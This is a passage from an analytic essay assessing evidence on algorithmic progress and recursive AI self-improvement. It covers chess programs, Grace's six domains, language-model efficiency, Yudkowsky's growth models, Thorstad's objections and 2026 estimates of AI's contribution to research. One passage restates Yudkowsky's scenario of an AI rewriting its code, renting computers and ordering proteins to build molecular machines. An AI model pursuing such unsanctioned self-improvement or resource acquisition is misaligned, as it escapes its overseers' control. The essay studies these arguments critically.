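Their example of a better algorithm comes from chess. IBM's Deep Blue played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, using about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. A program called Deep Junior did the same in 2003 with 0.015 trillion. (An online draft of the chapter had 0.15 trillion, a slip that would have made the improvement tenfold instead of a hundredfold.) If progress was steady over the six years, the computing power needed for world-class chess halved every

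72 / log₂ 100 = 72 / 6.64 ≈ 10.8 months.

That is about twice as fast as the number of transistors on a chip was doubling.

Muehlhauser and Salamon took the figures from a 2004 paper by two engineers, Mark Richards and Gary Shaw. Richards and Shaw started from Moravec's estimate that Deep Blue was equivalent to a general-purpose computer running 1 to 3 trillion instructions per second. They chose 1.5 trillion for "arithmetic convenience", which made the improvement a round hundredfold. Their figure for Deep Junior is the peak speed of the computer it ran on, which the program may not have reached.

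Deep Blue is hard to compare with an ordinary computer because most of its power came from 480 custom chips that could do nothing but play chess. Its designer, Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, put its sustained speed at 200 million chess positions a second. He reckoned that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chip did for one position, which makes about 8 trillion instructions per second. Deep Junior examined 3 million positions a second on eight processors, as Rediff (2003) reported. The size of the improvement depends on which of these figures one uses:

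| What one counts | Deep Blue | Deep Junior | Improvement | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions per second, Moravec's low estimate | 1 trillion | 0.015 trillion | 67-fold | 12 months |
| Instructions per second, Richards and Shaw's choice | 1.5 trillion | 0.015 trillion | 100-fold | 11 months |
| Instructions per second, Moravec's high estimate | 3 trillion | 0.015 trillion | 200-fold | 9 months |
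| Instructions per second, Hsu's estimate | 8 trillion | 0.015 trillion | 533-fold | 8 months |
| Positions per second | 200 million | 3 million | 67-fold | 12 months |

Hsu's figure gives the largest improvement, but part of it comes from translating circuits into instructions. At its peak speed, Deep Junior's computer could run about 5,000 instructions per position, an eighth of Hsu's 40,000. Hsu explained that a method too slow for software can work well in a chip, so nobody writing a program would have copied what his chips did. The improvement disappears if the two machines are compared by floating-point operations. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the machine's speed as 11.38 billion a second, which presumably leaves out the chess chips and is no more than Deep Junior's computer could do.

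The two programs' results also differed slightly. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½, while Deep Junior drew 3–3, with one win each and four draws, according to FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003). By then Kasparov had lost his title to Vladimir Kramnik, though he was still the top-ranked player. Half a point in six games is too little to show that either program was stronger. The two programs never played each other because IBM had retired Deep Blue after the 1997 match.

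Deep Blue is also a poor starting point for measuring efficiency, because its makers weren't trying to be efficient. Hsu wrote that more work on the software could have made it two to four times as fast, but his team preferred to spend the time on chess knowledge. The example supports the claim that programs got much better at using their hardware between 1997 and 2003, but not an estimate of the rate. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) attributed forty years of progress in computer chess mostly to hardware. He thought it had taken a handful of good ideas and "especially" a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that computers could explore.

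### Large datasets and borrowed ideas

Muehlhauser and Salamon's second claim is that the greatest advances in speech recognition and machine translation came from huge collections of speech and text that people had transcribed or translated, not from faster computers or cleverer hand-written rules. They cite *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google. Halevy and his co-authors argued that these two tasks had gone well because people already produce many examples of them for their own purposes, as governments do when they translate documents. They found that where such examples exist, a simple model with a lot of data usually beats an elaborate model with less.

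Strong new evidence for this claim appeared within months. In autumn 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, a neural network they had trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures, in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. The basic method was decades old, but the large dataset and the graphics processors to make use of it were new. Developers have since trained language models on trillions of words, and this claim has held up best of the three.

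Muehlhauser and Salamon gave a weaker reason for expecting datasets to keep growing. They pointed to the falling cost of storage, with the density of magnetic disks doubling about every 18 months. But Halevy and his co-authors had relied on examples that people produced anyway, and cheaper storage doesn't make people write more.

Their third claim is that neuroscience and psychology would go on supplying AI with methods. Neural networks had come from neuroscience, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, had come from psychology. Experts expected such borrowing to continue and perhaps accelerate. The history is right, but the forecast looks doubtful. In 2017, researchers working on machine translation developed the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. They wanted a network they could train in parallel and weren't trying to imitate the brain.

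### The slowdown hypothesis

Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, cognitive scientists at the University of Messina, drew the opposite lesson from the history of neuroscience. In "The Slowdown Hypothesis", their chapter for Eden and colleagues, they accept that people may one day build human-like machines. But they think each success in imitating part of the mind reveals other parts nobody knew about, so the goal moves further away as researchers make progress.

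They turn this into a simple model. Each mental ability has a shortfall, which is 1 when machines can't do it at all and 0 when they do it as well as anyone could want. Research makes every shortfall shrink exponentially. The sum of the shortfalls, D, measures how far AI has to go. But after a certain number of years, a fraction of the existing lines of research each produce a new one, which starts with a shortfall of 1.

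Suppose there is one ability at first, every shortfall halves every ten years, and every line of research produces a new one in the same time. After ten years the first shortfall is 0.5 and the new one is 1, so D has risen from 1 to 1.5. It reaches 2.75 after twenty years and about 5.4 after thirty. D keeps growing even though machines improve at every ability on the list. Faster research doesn't stop the growth. If every shortfall fell to a tenth every ten years, D would still reach about 4.2 after thirty years, because most of it comes from the newest abilities.

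Plebe and Perconti recognise that it seems paradoxical for AI to be further from its goal after a century of progress. They explain that D covers only the abilities that researchers have identified. They also give a fuller version that includes undiscovered abilities, but set it aside because nobody can know in advance how many there are. The fuller version matters more than they allow. An undiscovered ability already has a shortfall of 1, so discovering it adds nothing to the full total. If the complete list is finite and machines never get worse at anything, the full total cannot rise. Their model instead shows a rise in people's estimate of how much work remains.

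In another version, later abilities matter less and new ones appear less often, so D stays around 1 for a hundred years. This is more reasonable, but it depends on rates that Plebe and Perconti chose for illustration and did not measure.

Plebe and Perconti's evidence comes mainly from vision. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered how cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to what an animal sees, which looked like a first step towards artificial sight. But that area turned out to handle only a small part of visual processing, and the simplest part. Plebe and Perconti draw a tree of 13 lines of research on simulating vision, from orientation and colour to faces, and admit that their choice of branches is largely subjective. They give a similar account of language. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman's neural network learned some grammar from a vocabulary of just a few words, and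 they say that no model in the next twenty years achieved anything comparable.

They also denied that chess programs were a step towards general intelligence, partly because they misunderstood how Deep Blue worked. They described it as looking up the current position in a database of 700,000 grandmaster games, at 200 million positions a second. According to Hsu, the 200 million were positions that might arise later in the game, which Deep Blue generated and evaluated itself. But they were right that Deep Blue could do little besides play chess.

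The trend in vision reversed almost as soon as the chapter appeared. After AlexNet, researchers increasingly trained one network to do tasks that had been studied separately, and language models later did the same for translation, summarising and answering questions. Plebe and Perconti had accepted that a new paradigm could replace several older lines of research, as neural networks already had. But they expected the interactions between different lines to slow progress even more. They also wrote that no artificial system had ever designed a new algorithm, but Ord lists cases where systems have since done so.

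In his printed reply, Yudkowsky treats Plebe and Perconti's model as a claim that extra effort brings less and less intelligence. He answers that evolution shows the reverse, since getting from the first brains to *Australopithecus* took far longer than getting from *Australopithecus* to humans, under roughly constant selection pressure. He also complains that they invented a plausible-sounding model and ignored the record of evolution and technology, which the model would have predicted very badly.

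His first point answers a slightly different argument from the one they made. They claim only that the number of abilities keeps growing, not that progress on any single ability becomes harder, and a creature can evolve without anyone listing what it will need. But he is right that they didn't check their curve against the past, and neither side had measured how fast algorithms improve.

### Grace's six domains

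Katja Grace, a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected such measurements the following year in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013). She used existing records, such as competition results and ratings, for areas where performance is easy to measure, and called the report "a collection of first glances". To estimate how much of the progress came from software, she subtracted what better hardware had probably contributed from the total.

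Boolean satisfiability (SAT), one of her subjects, is the problem of determining whether some choice of true and false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Mixed integer programming, another of her subjects, finds the best plan when some of the quantities have to be whole numbers, as when an airline assigns aircraft to routes. Elo ratings measure chess players' relative strength, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them.

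| Domain | Rate of progress | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 5–15% a year in competitions | Each competition used fixed hardware |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year for four decades | About half, with very noisy estimates |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year for three decades | About half |
| Factoring | Record grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades | Unclear: computing power rose ten-thousandfold |
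| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed roughly doubled each year for some programs | None: modern hardware throughout |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, faster for some vision tasks | No overall estimate |

Overall, Grace found that algorithms had contributed between 50% and 100% as much as hardware. If that comparison is in doublings, and hardware doubles in power every 18 months, algorithms double in efficiency every 18 to 36 months. This is good progress, but considerably slower than the doubling every 11 months suggested by comparing Deep Blue with Deep Junior. Her chess data also suggest a slower rate. If software supplied half of the 50 points a year, and doubling a program's speed adds about 50 points, then better software was equivalent to doubling speed every two years. That is an eightfold improvement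 over six years, compared with the hundredfold improvement suggested by Deep Blue and Deep Junior.

People tend to report on the algorithms that have improved most, so Grace trusts competitions more than examples chosen afterwards. For instance, in his reply to Modis, Kurzweil quotes the mathematician Martin Grötschel on a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Processors became about 1,000 times faster over that period, and better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of about 43,000, halving it every 12 months. Grace includes this problem in her data, but warns that mixed integer programming came to people's attention because of gains like these. By contrast, the SAT solvers improved by 5–15% a year, a rate at which they would take between 5 and 14 years to double in speed.

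*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Thompson and Sherry, 2022), a later and much larger survey, confirms that the famous cases are unusual. It used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to trace the history of families of algorithms. Around half of the families had improved little or not at all. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% had improved at least as much as hardware.

Grace also found that progress was usually incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. Shaw and Richards, in a 2004 abstract titled *Sustaining the Exponential Growth of Embedded Digital Signal Processing Capability*, had described algorithms as improving in sudden, unpredictable leaps. Both can be true, because a single discovery may transform one calculation, while a chess program's rating averages over its many parts.

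She warned against reading too much into her finding about machine learning, the only one that might seem to favour Plebe and Perconti. Progress that slows on one measure can speed up on another. Going from 90% to 95% accuracy adds only five percentage points, but it halves the remaining errors and may make a translation program far more useful than going from 30% to 35% would. The slowdown also didn't last, and AI Impacts added a note to its summary of her results saying that machine learning had progressed faster since 2013.

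### Language models and the effect of scale

Researchers now usually express algorithmic progress as the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In 2020, OpenAI found that matching AlexNet's performance at image recognition took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

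In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from. They took the total since 2012 to be about 22,000-fold. By training small models with and without the period's main innovations, they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements they found in the literature contributed less than another factor of ten, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

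They found most of it when they trained models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, grows with the computation used for training. Extrapolating this advantage to the largest models helped bring the total they could explain to 6,930-fold.

Shaw and Richards give an older example of the same effect. Between 1945 and 1985, better methods for solving a common type of equation on a grid with N points along each side reduced the work by a factor of about N⁴/60, which is about 1,100 when N is 16 and about 280,000 when N is 64. The same discoveries therefore reduced the work by a factor 256 times larger on the larger grid.

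Estimates for language models differ partly for this reason and partly because they measure different things. In another paper, *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running a model that achieves a given test score had fallen five- to tenfold a year. They attributed about threefold a year to algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that gains from algorithms and other efficiencies were about fourfold a year.

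| Estimate | What it measures | Rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training, 2012–2023 | About 2.8-fold a year | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Training, 2012–2023 | Less than 100-fold in total | More than 20 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | Training, 2012–2023 | 6,930-fold in total | 10 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | Running a model | About 3-fold a year | 8 months |
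| Amodei | Overall efficiency | About 4-fold a year | 6 months |

All of these estimates are uncertain. Nobody has trained an LSTM with as much computation as developers now use, so the figure for the largest models comes from extending a trend well beyond the experiments. Amodei's figure is a guess, and although he can see unpublished results, he also has a product to sell.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, scale accounts for about half or more of the progress they can explain. A 6,930-fold gain is 12.8 doublings, and small models account for at most 6.6 of them. This is also a problem for Grace's method, because subtracting hardware's contribution works only if better algorithms would have helped as much on slower machines.

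Muehlhauser and Salamon were right that better methods can save enormous amounts of computation. The rate implied by their chess example is close to current estimates for the largest models, though this is more luck than measurement. They described such gains as needing no extra hardware and listed algorithms, data and hardware as separate ways to speed up AI, but for language models the three have worked together.

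## Returns to intelligence, from Yudkowsky's 2013 report onward

Records of algorithmic progress show how quickly people have improved software, but Good's argument depends on how much faster progress becomes once the software does the improving. Yudkowsky (2013) made this the central problem of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. An AI could use its intelligence to obtain more computers, faster ones or better algorithms, become more intelligent as a result, and reinvest the gain in the same way. He called the result the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He thought Chalmers, Muehlhauser and Salamon had already answered the claim that an explosion is impossible in principle, and that the open question was how large these returns are.

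Yudkowsky explained the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The number k is how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, and the reaction couldn't have kept going without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

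How soon a return arrives therefore matters as much as how large it is. An investment that pays 0.1% an hour, with returns reinvested, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, compared with 100-fold for one that pays that return only at the end of the year. For the same reason, Yudkowsky expected an AI to rewrite its own code or rent existing computers before waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

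Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", an amount of work w brings an improvement of only log w. Using logarithms to base 10, a million units of work yield 6 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 6 raises the yield to about 6.000003, so progress stops almost at once. In an "intelligence combustion", AI grows as the world economy does, at an exponential rate that rises gradually as machines do more of the work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. In an "intelligence explosion", which Yudkowsky expects, the returns are large and arrive quickly.

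Yudkowsky's example of an explosion is an AI that improves its software until it can predict the structure of proteins, then orders custom proteins from a laboratory and uses them to build molecular machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020 without being generally intelligent, and no molecular factories followed. The ability to predict protein structures was therefore weaker evidence of great power than Yudkowsky supposed.

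### A one-line growth model

Yudkowsky wanted people to write down their positions as return curves, so that history could rule some of them out. The simplest curve comes from the equation

dI/dt = Iʳ,

where I is the AI's intelligence, starting at 1, and r determines how growth depends on the level already reached. If r is 0.5, intelligence at time t is (1 + t/2)². If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is 2, intelligence is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

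For the table, suppose that intelligence grows at 10% a year to begin with, which makes one unit of t equal to ten years.

| r | Intelligence at time t | Years to 100 times the start | Years to 1,000 times the start | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 180 | 612 | Never infinite |
| 0.9 | (1 + t/10)¹⁰ | 58 | 100 | Never infinite |
| 1 | eᵗ | 46 | 69 | Never infinite |
| 1.1 | 1/(1 − t/10)¹⁰ | 37 | 50 | 100 |
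| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 9.9 | 9.99 | 10 |

Chalmers's proportionality thesis corresponds to r = 1 if every generation of AI takes equally long to design the next, because each generation brings the same percentage gain in intelligence. If that percentage shrinks as intelligence rises, r is below 1. Chalmers also expected later generations to design their successors faster, because they would run on faster hardware. In that case r can be above 1 even if the percentage gain per generation stays the same.

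When r is 0.5, the proportionality thesis is false, but intelligence still passes every level eventually. A hundredfold increase takes 180 years, which is too slow for Chalmers's "within decades". The same increase takes 58 years when r is 0.9 and 37 years when r is 1.1, although intelligence becomes infinite in finite time only when r is 1.1. Whether r is just above or just below 1 therefore makes rather little difference over the range that Chalmers's argument covers, though it matters enormously in the very long run.

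Yudkowsky's k differs from r. A chain reaction with any constant k above 1 grows exponentially, so its r is 1, and a higher k only makes the growth faster. The equation is also much simpler than any real process, in which r could change as easy improvements run out or new ones become possible.

### Evolution and brain size

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution, which he had already used against Plebe and Perconti. By his dates, the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the change from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took 1.8 million. He admits that these are just convenient fossils, and that nobody has measured how much intelligence each interval added. But hominid brains seem to have grown at a steady or slightly accelerating rate, and he thinks strongly diminishing returns would have slowed that growth.

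He then asks what would happen if a mind did the work that natural selection had done from outside, which he calls "folding in" the curve. If constant outside selection raises intelligence by the same amount every million years, r is 0. If the mind supplies the effort instead, in proportion to its intelligence, the equation becomes dI/dt = I, and r is 1. Under that assumption, folding in always adds one to r. Intelligence that had risen steadily under natural selection would therefore grow exponentially, and intelligence that had risen at an accelerating rate would grow faster than that.

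Yudkowsky recognises that selection for intelligence probably became stronger as hominids competed more with their brains. If so, the later intervals contain more selection than their length suggests, which could hide diminishing returns. He replies that the returns can't have fallen very far, because few improvements to the brain would have spread if each had brought only a tiny benefit. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of only about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With a 3% advantage and 100,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the time is 768 generations.

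This limits how far the benefits to survival and reproduction could have fallen, but those benefits are not the same as gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky says the two could differ, for example, if everyone wanted the cleverest mate, because a slight mental advantage could then bring a large reproductive one. An AI researcher gets no such bonus for being slightly better than a rival.

Yudkowsky's argument from brain size is more modest. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but he thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms. A better algorithm lets a smaller brain do the same work, and since the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, evolution could have shrunk it to save energy. Brains grew instead. He infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, much as more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more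 on light.

Yudkowsky concludes only that the improvement didn't require exponentially larger brains, and says he knows relatively little about the returns on brain size. Difficult births may have kept heads from growing further. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than modern humans, which suggests there was no strong recent selection pressure for size alone.

A more serious objection is that much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from language, which lets knowledge accumulate over generations. Crossing the threshold to language could have brought an enormous gain that greater intelligence would never repeat. Yudkowsky replies that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have crossed every important threshold, especially when people can't copy their skills or rewrite their own brains. His reply seems reasonable, but he concedes that growth records can hardly confirm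 or refute claims about one-time gains.

### Chess, chips and the economy

Chess offers evidence for both optimists and pessimists. Exponentially more computing power brings only a steady rise in a program's Elo rating, which looks like the fizzle. But better algorithms have also brought large gains. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, rated about 2,700 on 11.8 billion floating-point operations a second, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, rated 3,202 on 2.4 billion. His figure for Deep Blue presumably omits the chess chips, as IBM's does, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much computing power was saved.

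Moore's law is the simplest example of folding in. If the engineers run on the computers they design, the result is the speed explosion that Yudkowsky described in 1996. Treated as a continuous process, this explosion follows the curve with r = 2. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the speed would actually become infinite, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. He uses the example to argue that a trend produced by engineers should change when the engineers change.

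Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why a chart showed Moore's law continuing at the same pace after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this treated the trend as more fundamental than the people who caused it. He compared the mistake to one that the economist Robert Lucas had criticised in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, but the relationship shifted once governments tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a model of what causes progress that could predict how a trend would respond to faster or more intelligent researchers.

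Hanson distrusted such models because their main quantities, such as the difficulty of a discovery, are hard to observe. He preferred the "outside view", comparing an event with similar past events instead of reasoning from its details. Psychologists have found that this works better for predicting when someone will finish their Christmas shopping. Yudkowsky objected that people disagree about which events are similar. For comparison, Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose the beginnings of farming and industry, and one sceptic chose failed prophecies of a new world. Yudkowsky is right that the outside view gives no single answer here, but Hanson's complaint is also valid, and Yudkowsky accepts that it is hard to fit a complicated model to limited data.

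World economic output has grown roughly exponentially, which fits the combustion view. Yudkowsky replies that this growth came from human brains whose size, speed and basic design nobody could improve, so it is a poor guide to minds that can improve all three. The record of science suggests weaker returns. The number of papers doubles about every 27 years, but he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

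One explanation is that discoveries get harder to make. Yudkowsky thinks it more likely that human groups work inefficiently. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won an online chess game against a team of more than 50,000 people. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that adding people is a poor substitute for a better mind. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which he says weakens the example substantially. He also says that the sociology of science isn't really his field.

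It matters which explanation is right, because AI systems that can copy their skills and exchange whole trains of thought might avoid the inefficiencies of human groups but would face the same shortage of easy discoveries.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. His main objection is that nobody has given good reasons to expect the rapid, sustained growth in intelligence that would have to follow. As a warning, he describes a 1960 model of world population that fitted the past well and predicted an infinite population in 2026. The United Nations instead expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

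Thorstad says the intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. But how extraordinary it is depends on what it is compared with, and Yudkowsky and Hanson had already failed to agree on the right comparison. Thorstad also interprets most defenders as predicting growth that becomes infinite in finite time, which requires r above 1. Chalmers's argument needs only an r of about 1 for long enough, so an argument against infinite growth doesn't refute it.

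Thorstad cites evidence from several fields that ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. To keep Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, the chip industry had to increase its research effort eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines won't remove it.

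He uses the figure for chips against Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom divides the effort that goes into improving an AI by its "recalcitrance", the amount of effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit:

rate of improvement = effort / recalcitrance.

If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance falls as 1/I, then dI/dt = I², the equation with r = 2. To support the assumption that recalcitrance falls, Bostrom supposes that a system doubles in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and progress in software. Constant effort would then produce ever larger absolute gains, so each unit of improvement would take less effort than the last.

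Thorstad answers that effort was far from constant and that recalcitrance therefore rose. He is right about the effort, but his conclusion doesn't follow for hardware. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it rose about three-million-fold in those 43 years. Although the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, the effort per extra transistor fell by a factor of more than 160,000. Bostrom defines recalcitrance per unit, so it fell almost as fast as he supposed. If progress is proportional to effort, correcting his assumption of constant effort lowers r from 2 to about 1.8.

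The history of chip development supports an argument Yudkowsky made in 2013. He said that if difficulty increased along a smooth curve steep enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, human engineers could never have made chips improve exponentially, as they did. Chip history shows that difficulty can rise a great deal without preventing rapid growth if research effort rises too, as it did by about 14% for every doubling of transistors. If AI did the research, growth could continue at the same rate as long as each doubling made the AI 14% more effective at designing chips.

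Thorstad's strongest objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If AI's effectiveness at research rose only with the logarithm of computing power, it would soon gain less than 14% from each doubling, and growth would slow.

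The evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. If doubling a program's speed adds 50 points, it multiplies the odds by about 1.33, so exponential growth in speed produces exponential growth in the odds. But nobody knows whether research ability resembles the odds, the rating or neither. Thorstad is right that growth in hardware doesn't establish growth in intelligence, but the linear graphs don't show that intelligence grows too slowly for an intelligence explosion.

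Thorstad also says that one bottleneck could stop the process, and that the size of atoms will eventually limit how small transistors can get. Yudkowsky had considered the delay that experiments might cause. He noted that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that they are shorter of researchers' time than of equipment, though he allowed that telescopes and particle accelerators are exceptions. Neither Thorstad nor Yudkowsky shows how much improvement is possible before a limit applies.

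Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance include adding data and hardware, improving brain emulations and making a single clever discovery about software. Thorstad finds most of these plausible as improvements but sees no reason to think they would be large and sustained enough. An AI might learn a lot from the whole Library of Congress, for example, but humanity already has that knowledge. His criticism is fair, because Bostrom shows how progress could speed up for a while but not how r behaves over many generations.

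### Measuring the feedback in 2026

The argument so far has relied on evolution, chess and chips because AI wasn't doing any AI research. Now that it does some, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have tried to measure the feedback directly. They ask whether AI progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps people find still better algorithms. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1%, progress accelerates by itself. The percentage increase in pace is r, with algorithmic efficiency in place of intelligence.

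They turn the test into a product of three quantities, which has to be greater than 1:

- the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%
- the increase in research effort that comes from making AI more capable
- the increase in capability that comes from better algorithms.

They take the return on research effort to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Their estimate of 6.5 for the effect of better algorithms means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

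This method avoids the problem of units in Chalmers's thesis. If the capability scale is stretched, each point is worth less research effort, but better algorithms add more points, so the product of the two stays the same.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence of how much research effort each point adds. For a rough estimate, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies at the time of the earlier model had not established that AI made engineers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

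The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers, also based on self-reports, gave 1.4 to 2 times. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would roughly double the return on research. The table shows the product of the three quantities under each assumption, with research effort tripling every year.

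| Productivity gain over 16 points | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1, and even that assumes that a gain in people's productivity produces an equal gain in research effort. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so if human work accounts for a third of the effort, making people four times as productive raises the total by a factor of only about 1.6. The result is reasonable but not strong evidence that r has averaged below 1 since early 2025.

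The product shows whether r is above or below 1, but the exact value of r also depends on how well research scales with effort. With a product of 0.56, r would be about 0.56 if doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery, and about 0.78 if doubling the effort raises the rate by only 41%.

Cunningham and colleagues collect other self-reported figures from the companies. Anthropic says the lines of code its engineers merge each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In its comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. OpenAI says the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months.

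These figures show that AI's role in research is growing quickly, but none of them measures r. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and the computing share measures OpenAI's inputs rather than its results. Even a real doubling in the pace of research would leave r uncertain, because a one-time gain can speed up progress without making later gains larger. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this distinction with a "reproduction number" much like Yudkowsky's k. In its simplest model, more productive research speeds up progress without affecting whether improvements amplify one another.

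The average since early 2025 may also be a poor guide to the present. Cunningham and colleagues think each gain in capability now helps research more than it used to, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for researchers than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of them described the paper's calibration as "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

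An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose an AI gets very good at making one part of the training process more efficient. If that part already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, the AI can at most double its efficiency. Progress would then slow unless the AI started improving the other parts. AI might also become excellent at research tasks whose results a computer can check, without improving as much at other work.

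If new algorithms bring larger gains in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, an AI that invents them may need more chips before it benefits fully. In that case, estimates from a period of rapid growth in computing power could overstate what better algorithms would achieve without that growth. But more capable AI also brings in more revenue, which buys more chips, and this economic loop could sustain an acceleration even if better algorithms alone could not. It would probably be slower than one driven by algorithms, because someone has to build the chips and data centres.

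Better data would narrow the uncertainty. The companies haven't published how much of their research budgets they spend on running AI researchers, or enough about recent training runs to show how fast their algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for direct measures of how much AI contributes to research, such as the share of technical advances it produces. They suggest a randomised trial, which could show how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity.

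## How the authors qualified their dates

Even a precise value of r would show only how quickly AI could improve itself, not when human-level AI will arrive. Good's predicted date had passed by 2010, and the people who restated his argument were cautious about predicting new ones.

### Centuries and decades

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought "within years" would not have been unreasonable for the later steps, and noted that some people would say days for the last one. He concluded that there would be AI++ "before too long", which he defined as one "before long" plus two "soon after"s. If "centuries" means three centuries and "decades" means five decades, AI++ would arrive by about 2410.

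Chalmers described his timescale of centuries as conservative, since many advocates had predicted AI within decades, but still close enough to the present to be interesting. In 2012 it helped him answer Igor Aleksander, who had argued that existing AI was a long way from the human level. Chalmers replied that this might cast doubt on AI within years, and perhaps within decades, but cast little doubt on AI within centuries. He was right, but he could have given the same reply to almost any evidence about the state of AI in 2012.

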